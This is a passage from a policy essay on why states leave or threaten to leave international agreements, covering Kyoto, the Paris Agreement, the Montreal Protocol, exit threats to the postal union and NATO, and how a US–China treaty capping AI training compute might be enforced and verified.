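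The other parties had won Russia's and Japan's support partly by allowing both countries to emit more, which weakened the treaty they were trying to save. The economist Christoph Böhringer calculated in 2002 that Kyoto would barely cut emissions if the United States stayed out and Russia and Ukraine freely sold their surplus emission rights. Much of the surplus went unsold, so the actual result was probably better. A later study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets, though nine did so only by buying credits. Many of the others had easy targets because their economies had shrunk after 1990.

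The United States faced no penalty for staying out of Kyoto, because the treaty had none for non-parties. In 2012 American emissions were still around 5% above their 1990 level.

### Canada leaves before the bill arrives

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 with a target of cutting emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said meeting the target would cost C$14 billion, or C$1,600 per family, and that a treaty without limits on the United States and China could not work.

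Kent's C$14 billion cost estimate was probably too high. Canada would have exceeded its allowance by roughly 700 million tonnes over five years, so his estimate assumes a price of about C$20 a tonne. UN emission credits cost around €5 a tonne when he spoke and less than €1 a year later. Buying that many credits would have raised the price, but probably not enough to justify his figure.

Under Kyoto's penalty rule, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. The rule could only work if the country stayed in and accepted another target. Canada gave a year's notice, and its exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended. It bought no credits and faced no sanctions from the other parties.

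Japan and Russia remained parties to the Kyoto Protocol but refused targets for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. This was easier than withdrawing and left them just as free to emit. The states that did accept targets produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. The amendment containing those targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Out of Paris, back in, and out again

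The 2015 Paris Agreement dealt with the Senate's main complaint by asking every state, rich or poor, to write its own pledge. The agreement requires a new pledge every five years and regular reports on progress, but it does not require states to keep their pledges.

A government gains little legal freedom by leaving a treaty like the Paris Agreement. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave anyway, arguing that the agreement was unfair to American workers. The three-year wait and one-year notice period in Article 28 delayed the exit. The United States gave notice on the first possible day and left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden, who won, applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and US membership resumed on 19 February 2021 (21st Century Chronicle), after 107 days outside the agreement.

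The exit in Trump's second term took only a year, from notice on 27 January 2025 to departure on 27 January 2026. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notification of this exit, quotes Article 28, which counts the three-year wait from the date the agreement took effect "for a Party". On that wording, rejoining in 2021 started a new wait, but that wait ended eleven months before Trump returned to office. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counts Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside the agreement.

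The United States has also become the first country to give notice that it will leave the 1992 climate convention. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), it gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. As of early December 2026, the country is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

Leaving the convention would make returning to the Paris Agreement harder than it was in 2021, because only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement. Carbon Brief reports that joining the convention takes 90 days after a government files the papers, and joining the Paris Agreement takes another 30. Rejoining the convention might also require another Senate vote, which is why Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the United States now has no way to return. American politicians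 at the UN climate summit in Turkey in November were more hopeful, and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). A return would not be unusual, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about half of the countries that leave an international organisation later rejoin it.

### Did other countries follow?

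Finke found that no other party has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. Argentina came closest. President Javier Milei, who dismisses the idea of human-caused warming, called his delegates home from the 2024 climate summit a week after Trump's election, and his government said it was reconsidering its membership. Argentina stayed in, but it didn't file the pledge due in February 2025 until November 2026, and the new pledge loosened its limit on emissions, according to *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026).

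The effect on other countries' pledges is harder to measure. Resources' *If the endangerment finding structurally hampers US climate policy* says that the rest of the world continued its climate policies after the first American exit, but warns that the second could do more damage. It argues that countries face more pressure when a large economy makes an ambitious pledge, and less when that pledge is modest.

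The direct effect of losing the American pledge is small. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to the warming expected by 2100. This estimate counts only the change in American pledges. If all governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035, the group would still expect 2.6°C of warming, so most of the gap to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal comes from other countries' targets being too weak.

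The same group names Canada and New Zealand, along with the United States, as countries that are rolling back climate policy at a staggering rate. Canada and New Zealand both had domestic reasons, so their rollbacks are not clear evidence that they were imitating the United States. For example, Canada scrapped its carbon charge on consumers in 2025 after years of complaints about the cost of living. In survey experiments in the United States and China, published in 2019, the political scientists Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that other countries' failure to keep their commitments did little to reduce support for the Paris Agreement among respondents.

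Climate finance has fallen much further. Rich countries had pledged around $40 billion a year in public money to help poorer ones, but their current pledges total only $11.7 billion a year, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Biden had promised $11.4 billion a year, so the loss of American money would explain about two-fifths of the drop. Most of the earlier pledges ran out in 2025, and Germany, France and Japan have not yet replaced theirs. Experts told Gabbatiss that wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right make new pledges difficult. This doesn't show that European governments cut their pledges because the Americans did, though the American exit made cutting less embarrassing.

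Others have sometimes replaced lost funding. The United States used to pay about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat, and the billionaire Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover that share.

A large state can do more damage by opposing an agreement than by being absent from it. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization, of which the United States is still a member, was considering a plan to cut emissions from shipping. The Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that backed the plan, and member governments postponed the decision.

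The November 2026 climate summit also ended without agreement on its main proposed deal. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text, which Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) says lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. The United States was absent, so it did not block the deal. But Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator quoted in Carbon Brief's explainer, argues that the country often acted as a broker, so its absence may have made a compromise harder to find.

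### Staying in without complying

Far more states have neglected the Paris Agreement than have left it. About 95% of states missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the UN Environment Programme's yearly assessment. By October 2026, about two-thirds of all countries had submitted one, according to a UN summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Late pledges do little direct harm if governments keep cutting emissions in the meantime.

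Weak pledges matter more than withdrawals, and a government that files one on time breaks no rule. Even if governments carry out all current pledges in full, global emissions will fall by only 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path the UN still considers possible, which overshoots 1.5°C and comes back down by 2100, would need a 45% cut, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.

The United States also did much of its damage to the climate regime while it was still a member. In 2025, its last full year in the Paris Agreement, it sent nobody to the climate summit, stopped paying its contributions and did not file the emissions report that the convention requires. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, about 70% of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew, according to *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026). The UN attributes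 the rise to growing electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. The formal exit in January 2026 changed almost nothing the government was doing, so its date is a poor guide to when American restraint ended.

### How much carbon moves abroad?

Economists measure carbon leakage, the shift of emissions to countries without limits, as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. If a group of countries cuts 100 million tonnes and emissions outside the group rise by 14 million as a result, the leakage rate is 14%.

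That was the average across 25 modelling studies in a 2014 review by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion. Most estimates lay between 5% and 25%. Leakage on this scale reduces the value of acting in a group, but not by nearly enough to cancel it.

The empirical evidence is mixed. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared trade between countries with and without Kyoto targets, and estimated that the targets increased the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. This effect is hard to isolate because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before many countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have boomed anyway. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to allow for this.

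Studies of the EU's carbon market have reached a different conclusion. Since 2005, power stations and factories have had to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the market had shifted European manufacturing abroad in its early years, and neither did a study of multinational companies by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. But permits were cheap for most of that time, and the EU gave heavy industry most of its permits free to prevent leakage. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if steelmakers had to pay the full price.

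The EU will soon find out, because it is gradually replacing the free permits with a charge on imports. An importer of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity will pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions. Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and European permits cost €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the scheme is fully in force, the importer would owe €150, less any carbon price the steelmaker had already paid at home.

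Importers had to report emissions from October 2023 and became liable for the EU's carbon border charge in January 2026. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, they start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The charge starts very low because the original law removes only 2.5% of the free permits in 2026 and the last in 2034. Nobody can yet measure whether the charge reduces leakage, but in the models Branger and Quirion reviewed, a border charge cut the average leakage rate from 14% to 6%.

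The best evidence so far is how other governments have responded to the EU's carbon border charge. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both had other reasons, but if a carbon price applies either way, a government would rather collect the money itself. Britain plans a similar border charge from 2027. Russia has challenged the EU's charge at the World Trade Organization, and India has objected strongly.

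Foreign companies can also avoid the charge without cutting emissions. A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can sell the clean steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

Unlike the tariffs in Barrett's model, the charge does not depend on whether a country belongs to a treaty. Indian steelmakers pay it even though India is in the Paris Agreement, and the US withdrawal from the agreement does not increase what American steelmakers pay. The charge therefore gives governments a reason to price carbon, but not a reason to join a treaty or stay in one.

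### Why nobody left the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that companies put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and used to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required them to stop completely by 1996 instead. Developing countries got ten extra years.

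All 198 states that could join the ozone treaty have done so, and their use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. UN scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

States have been free to leave the ozone treaty for more than thirty years, so its exit rules do not explain why it held. According to Finke, the 1985 Vienna Convention, which underlies the Montreal Protocol, has an exit clause with the same structure as the Paris Agreement's, and the protocol itself lets a party leave on a year's notice. The Trump administration's January 2026 list of 66 international bodies to leave included the climate convention but not the ozone treaty.

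One reason to stay in the Montreal Protocol was that the countries using most of the world's CFCs gained a great deal from stopping. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In Barrett's model, a state that restrains itself alone always loses, but the estimated benefit to the United States of cutting CFCs alone was still about $1.4 trillion. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared these figures with an estimate for Kyoto, which put the American cost at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Later research puts the damage from climate change much higher, but the contrast helps explain why American governments treated the two treaties differently at the time.

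The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990, and later stopped exporting CFCs to non-parties and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered much of the electronics trade, but decided in 1993 that customs officers could not identify such goods. Non-parties could avoid the restrictions by showing that they were following the protocol's rules.

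The ozone treaty's trade restrictions mattered most to exporters. South Korea was expanding its CFC production in the late 1980s and sold refrigerators, cars and electronics abroad. It joined in 1992, partly to protect those sales. Taiwan, which other governments would not accept as a party, followed the rules anyway for the same reason. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the treaty, since they could not have sold the output to any member.

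China and India mainly wanted CFCs for their own people, so the threat to their trade did not win them over. In the late 1980s, most households in both countries had no refrigerator, and both governments planned to change that. A developing country could use up to 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year and still qualify for the extra ten years. If China and India had reached that limit, their roughly two billion people would have used around 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986.

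China and India refused to join the ozone treaty unless rich countries paid for them to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States at first opposed a new fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it gave way in June 1990. At a meeting in London that month, the parties set up a three-year fund of $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment, and it has since approved more than $4 billion in projects. China closed its last major CFC factories in 2007, and India stopped CFC production in 2008.

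India and China thus won the clearest concession any holdout has won from an environmental treaty. They received money for giving up a dangerous product, and the payments led to lower emissions, whereas the extra forest credit Russia gained in the Kyoto talks allowed more.

### Which of these did the work?

Trade limits, payments and cheap substitutes all helped the ozone treaty hold, but they influenced different countries. The trade limits helped to bring in South Korea and Taiwan. China and India stayed out even though the protocol already included those limits, and both joined soon after the payment fund appeared, so the payments probably persuaded them. Neither the limits nor the payments seem to have mattered much to the United States, which had strong reasons to act alone and whose companies were well placed to sell the substitutes.

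The penalties and payments would have achieved much less without cheap substitutes, though. Members lost little by refusing to trade in CFCs because they were giving them up anyway. The fund could be small because switching was cheap and sometimes even saved money. Northern Telecom, a Canadian electronics company, spent about $1 million to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and saved about $4 million.

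The treaty was partly responsible for the substitutes. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1987 most of those alternatives were not yet on sale, so the negotiators were betting that chemists could develop them.

The same rules worked more slowly for methyl bromide, a pesticide with worse alternatives. Farmers used it to clear soil of pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and rich countries had agreed to stop by 2005. American growers said they had no affordable replacement. The United States asked for exemptions, and the parties let it use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. The exemptions for strawberry fields lasted until 2016, more than a decade past the deadline. The treaty's penalties for non-parties stayed the same throughout,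 and the United States never threatened to leave.

Price also explains the worst known violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some companies, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The other parties could detect the violation from air measurements without inspecting factories, but they could not have detected a secret AI training run that way.

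In 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to extend the ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Kigali amendment is in effect a climate treaty. It sets binding limits for rich countries and, on later dates, for China and India, and it will restrict trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033. American chemical companies already had replacements to sell and lobbied for the amendment. The US Senate, which had voted 95–0 against the approach later adopted in the Kyoto Protocol, approved the Kigali amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

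## Do threats to leave win concessions?

China and India won a fund by refusing to join the ozone treaty until rich countries agreed to pay. A state that already belongs to an agreement can seek concessions by threatening to leave. The United States did this in 2018 with the Universal Postal Union and NATO. The postal union changed its rates within a year, but people still dispute whether the threat to leave NATO achieved anything.

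### How a threat works

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints are usually more effective when the person complaining could leave. But exit does not always put pressure on an organisation. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost their loudest critics. The government covered the lost income, so managers had little reason to improve.

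*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) applies this idea to states. Governments usually start with voice, which includes debating, voting and making backroom deals. If that fails, some threaten to leave to make the other members consider whether losing a member would be worse than changing the rules.

A state's threat to withdraw is strongest when the state would be better off outside than under the present terms and its departure would hurt the other members. The state must also demand a concession that would hurt them less than its departure would. In a hypothetical example, a state gets a benefit of 10 from membership and would get 12 outside, and the other members would together lose 10 if it left. Any concession that is worth more than 2 to the state and reduces the others' total benefit by less than 10 leaves everyone better off than an exit would.

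If the state would get only 8 outside the agreement, it is bluffing, and the others should refuse if they know this. Often they don't know. If the concession would leave them 3 worse off, they should make it whenever they think the chance that the state will leave is above 30%.

Other members may also be watching. If four of them would demand the same concession, giving way would mean losing 15 in total, more than the loss from letting the first state leave. The EU had a similar worry about offering Britain generous terms after the Brexit vote.

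### What a century of exits shows

The 387 withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied come from their larger dataset of 488 exits, which covers 534 organisations and 198 countries. They built it by searching news archives and adding information from the organisations themselves. The other 101 exits were suspensions, in which members shut a state out, usually after a coup, a seriously flawed election or another setback for democracy or human rights.

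Withdrawal is rare. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* reports that only 90 of the international organisations studied have ever had a member withdraw, and that about two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate some change.

States carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, according to an estimate that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite. The two researchers see this as evidence that states use threats to bargain, but it does not show how often the bargaining works. A state may stay because it got what it wanted, because its government never meant to leave, or because that government lost power. The Gambia gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, and a new president cancelled the notice a few months later. South Africa cancelled its notice after a domestic court ruled that the government should have asked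 parliament first. Neither decision to stay resulted from a concession by the International Criminal Court.

A state can win concessions even if it later carries out its threat to leave. Before Britain's 2016 referendum, Prime Minister David Cameron persuaded the other EU governments to let Britain temporarily limit benefits for newly arrived EU workers. Voters chose to leave anyway, and the deal lapsed. So if states made 100 threats and carried out 10, the number that won concessions could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

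The 90% figure is also uncertain. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. If every exit followed one of those threats, states carried out about 40% of them. The share would be as low as 10% only if about three-quarters of the exits came without a recorded threat. Researchers may have different standards for what counts as a threat. Counts based on news reports will also miss threats that diplomats made in private, including any that succeeded before becoming public.

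In case studies, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found that regional organisations often responded to threats and exits by strengthening their institutions. The outcome depended partly on how much pressure the threat created and on how power and preferences were distributed among the members. But an organisation can become stronger without giving the unhappy state what it asked for, so this finding doesn't measure whether the threats succeeded.

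In a 2023 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined when threats to leave achieve reform. They cite it in their 2026 brief, where they call the conditions for success "quite nuanced" and warn that others will stop believing a state that threatens too often. They have also written that even important states do not always get what they want, and that an exit alone rarely leads to deep reform.

Their statistics are clearer about who leaves. Those states are mainly dissatisfied ones that have drifted away from the other members or are losing power. A rising state can wait for better terms. By this logic, a country losing its lead in a technology would be more likely to threaten to leave than one catching up.

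### What leaving costs

How much a state would lose by leaving affects whether other members believe its threat to leave. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that withdrawal from an international organization is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other states also become less likely to sign treaties with a country that has left, or to elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. On average, the material losses were limited.

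That average covers only states that chose to leave economic organisations. States that would lose a lot by leaving mostly stay, so the average probably understates their losses if they left. But the United States, China and Russia have permanent seats on the Security Council, so they cannot lose an election to it.

The political scientist Averell Schmidt found that states that withdraw from treaties gain a reputation for inconsistency, and that the other members then ratify fewer treaties with them in the near future. This would matter little to a government that wanted nothing else from those countries.

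Leaving is also often reversible, although the share of leavers that return may be smaller than the half mentioned earlier. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put it at 40% in a 2024 article.

### Whaling

Most international organisations provide services or a place to negotiate. The International Whaling Commission is closer to a restraint agreement, because its members limit how many whales they catch.

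In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over their quotas. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that Britain and Japan dropped their threats when the commission adjusted its policies. The Netherlands left but returned in 1962 after further reforms. These concessions kept the commission together but weakened protection for whales. For two seasons the commission set no overall limit on catches in the Antarctic, where blue and fin whales were already badly depleted.

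Threats became less effective after 1982, when the commission agreed to ban commercial whaling. Most members opposed whaling altogether by then, so they would not bargain over quotas. Japan tried for decades to have the ban lifted, then announced in 2018 that it would leave. Iceland did better, leaving in 1992 and returning in 2002 with a formal reservation that exempted it from the ban. The other members accepted the reservation by a single vote.

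### The postal union changes its rates

The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency founded in 1874, sets the fees that national post offices pay each other for delivering foreign mail. Under a system dating from 1969, developing countries paid less than rich ones, and China still paid the lower rates. Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, said this cost the US Postal Service around $500 million a year, mainly because of small packages from China.

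In October 2018 the United States gave the required one year's notice that it would withdraw, but said it would stay if the union fixed the rates. This went further than a threat, because the United States would leave automatically after a year unless it stopped the process.

The American position was believable because the administration planned to set its own rates whether it stayed or left (Fortune, 2019). An exit would also have hurt both sides. The union's head, Bishar Hussein, told VOA (2019) that it would mean "a total disruption of services to that country", because a state that left would no longer be part of the union's postal territory. Many members sent a lot of mail to the United States, and American businesses would have faced the disruption shortly before Christmas.

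The members met in Geneva in September 2019, three weeks before the exit was due. They first voted 78–57 against the United States' preferred option, which would have let every country set its own rates immediately. The next day they approved a compromise without a formal vote. According to the Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* (2019), countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could set their own rates from July 2020. The deal protected low-volume developing countries from the sudden change. The United States then cancelled its notice.

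The US Chamber of Commerce wrote to Navarro that the reform debate "would never have materialized" if the administration had not considered leaving. The chamber is a business lobby and was writing to the official in charge, but the timing supports its claim. The members had agreed on the existing rates only in 2016 and probably would not have reopened them so soon otherwise.

The demand was also unusually easy to meet. It concerned a price, so the members could compromise on the amount or the timetable. Fifty-seven countries had voted for the stronger American proposal, which suggests that many shared the complaint. One Chinese postal official expected China to pay almost three times as much to send mail, but also to receive more for delivering it, which would offset part of the increase.

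By late 2019 the Trump administration had also given notice that it would leave UNESCO, the INF Treaty and a protocol on settling diplomatic disputes, but none of these notices led to a renegotiation.

### Did the threat to NATO work?

Trump had long complained that NATO's European members spent too little on defence. The political scientist Leonard Schütte said in an interview with the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2021) that Trump came close to announcing a US withdrawal at the alliance's July 2018 summit. Schütte believes that Congress would have prevented a formal exit, but that the announcement alone would have done irreparable damage. It could do so because NATO deters an attack only if a potential attacker expects the United States to fight.

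Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite NATO as a case where a threat worked, writing that the other members moved faster towards the target they had accepted in 2014 of spending 2% of GDP on defence. The timing is less convincing here than in the postal case. Spending by the European members and Canada had grown every year since 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea, and it grew faster in 2017 than in 2018 or 2019. Trump had been criticising the allies since his 2016 campaign, so his pressure may have had an effect before the summit. But that effect is hard to separate from fear of Russia, and much larger increases followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

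Some explanations of why Trump stayed in NATO stress the American foreign policy establishment or his personality. Schütte, who interviewed more than twenty senior officials for *Why NATO survived Trump*, argues that these explanations overlook Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general. In January 2019 Stoltenberg said on Fox News that the allies would add $100 billion to their defence spending by the end of 2020. He gave Trump credit for the increase, though some of it had begun before the 2018 summit. If Schütte is right about Stoltenberg's role, part of what Trump won was the chance to announce a success.

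The threats also returned in the spring of 2026 (Larres, *NATO and the Man of Chaos in the Oval Office*), although the allies had agreed the previous year to a much higher spending target. *Sweet Nothings* (Schütte, 2026) argues that it is counterproductive for Mark Rutte, Stoltenberg's successor, to try to manage Trump with praise. The postal union could settle the American complaint with one decision, but NATO's members cannot do so as easily because a president can always ask them to spend more.

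### When an exit spreads or ends an organisation

Members have more reason to give in to a threat if they think one exit could bring down the whole organisation. Such collapses are rare, but the departure of a powerful state makes other departures more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have followed Britain's example or had the same complaints.

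Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, closed its secretariat or held no full meeting for ten years, unless another body had replaced it. By this definition, 136 died. Only 7% of these deaths followed a withdrawal, and withdrawals in general did not clearly raise the risk of an organisation dying. The League of Nations, which lost more than half its members before it dissolved in 1946, was unusual.

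In the statistical model, the risk that an organisation would die was about five times as high in the year after a founding member announced that it was leaving. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 20 times. Organisations rarely die, and the data contain only 74 withdrawals by founders, so the result must depend on a small number of cases.

The same study found that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful state withdrew. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such an exit can lead to reforms or unite the remaining members, and that the powerful state often returns. This may be true, but the model's estimated risk of death after such an exit is practically zero, which usually means that no organisation in the data died in the following year. Only about 0.7% of organisations die in an average year, so we would expect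 fewer than one death after 100 withdrawals by powerful states even if the withdrawals had no effect. They report mostly similar results over longer periods. Even so, the evidence that these exits are seldom fatal is stronger than the evidence that they help.

### Threats to leave arms treaties

The dataset excludes arms treaties, and a two-party treaty ends if either party leaves. The reassuring figures on contagion and survival are therefore weak evidence about an AI agreement between the United States and China.

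A threat to leave a restraint agreement is easier to believe than a threat to leave the postal union, because the country that leaves regains the right to do what the agreement forbade instead of losing a service. If there are many parties, it may also still benefit from the others' restraint. But the concession is often harder to make, because the other parties may have to loosen the limits that were the reason for the agreement. The whaling commission loosened its limits in 1959, and the Kyoto parties loosened theirs when they gave Russia more forest credits.

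Two American threats in arms control failed because the other side could not or would not meet the demand. In January 2018 Trump said he would leave the Iran nuclear deal unless European governments helped to fix its flaws. They negotiated with his officials for months but could not change the deal without Iran's agreement, and he left in May. When the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019, it said the treaty would end unless Russia destroyed its forbidden missiles within six months, which Russia did not do. By contrast, North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice won talks and a security assurance, both small concessions for the United States.

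A threat to leave can also damage a restraint agreement even if the state never leaves. If one party to a compute cap hinted that it might withdraw, its rival would have reason to stockpile chips and prepare a large training run in case it did. The first party would then have reason to prepare too. A later concession might keep both in the agreement, but each would be able to exceed the cap more quickly than before.

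In an agreement between two AI rivals, threatening to leave amounts to threatening a race. In the earlier worked example, a race was worth −16 to each government and a halt by both was worth 0, so neither could believably threaten to leave. The threat would be believable only if the government making it appeared to think the risk of catastrophe in a race was below about 5%. A government that wanted better terms would therefore have a reason to play down the danger in public, whatever it believed in private.

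## Can an AI agreement be written so that leaving or staying out does not pay?

Threatening to leave an AI agreement would have little effect if leaving brought no advantage. Treaty drafters can use notice periods, trade penalties and payments to remove the advantage, but they developed these tools for weapons and pollutants that change slowly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.

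A compute cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers would keep finding better training methods. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years under a fixed cap, a training run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. The pace might drop if researchers had less computing for experiments, or rise if AI did more of the research. A single invention can also bring years of gains at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

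Governments controlled the warheads that earlier treaties limited, but private companies build frontier AI. A government that accepted a cap would have to impose it on firms with customers, investors and staff who can move abroad. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government could keep track of that many people, but a state outside the agreement could try to hire them.

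An AI limit is easier to enforce because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is developing its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

An AI agreement may also have to meet a higher standard than earlier treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, but the treaty still restrained nearly all its parties. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI agreement with the same record would fail. A government that worries mainly about a rival's military lead could tolerate more outsiders, as long as they were far behind in AI.

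### Can inspectors check a limit on AI?

The R Street Institute and Dodge and Hochberg both stress how hard treaties are to verify. But Dodge and Hochberg's example, a model that can write legal briefs or phishing campaigns, is about how people use a finished model. A compute cap limits the computing used to train a model, and training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

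MIRI proposes to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, and put it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

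Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. There they could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

MIRI thinks sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. By MIRI's figures for chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days. A run a hundred times larger, closer in size to the biggest runs of 2025, would take them more than three years. A cheater could therefore break the rule unnoticed but would struggle to reach the frontier, unless better software made small runs much more powerful.

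For that reason, MIRI would also ban research into more efficient training. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is the hardest part of the proposal to verify because, as MIRI acknowledges, a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

Similar methods already work for nuclear material. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Nobody has shown that a comparable system would work for rivals' AI data centres. MIRI expects that owners could probably defeat today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay switched off.

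One idea for separating permitted work from forbidden work is to connect the chips with slow cables, because with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. New training methods could remove that difference.

Dodge and Hochberg's objection is stronger for the models a treaty would still allow. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By November 2026, METR was finding that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation. Inspectors would now have to check whether permitted models were doing forbidden research, and MIRI does not know how hard that would be.

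MIRI's rules also contain a gap, because either the United States or China could veto a 24-hour search of its own territory. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours only if every member of the treaty's Executive Council agreed, and those two countries would be its only members at first. If one vetoed a search, the other would still have routine inspections and its own intelligence, and it could treat the veto as evidence of cheating.

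### Why exit clauses attract states and also let them go

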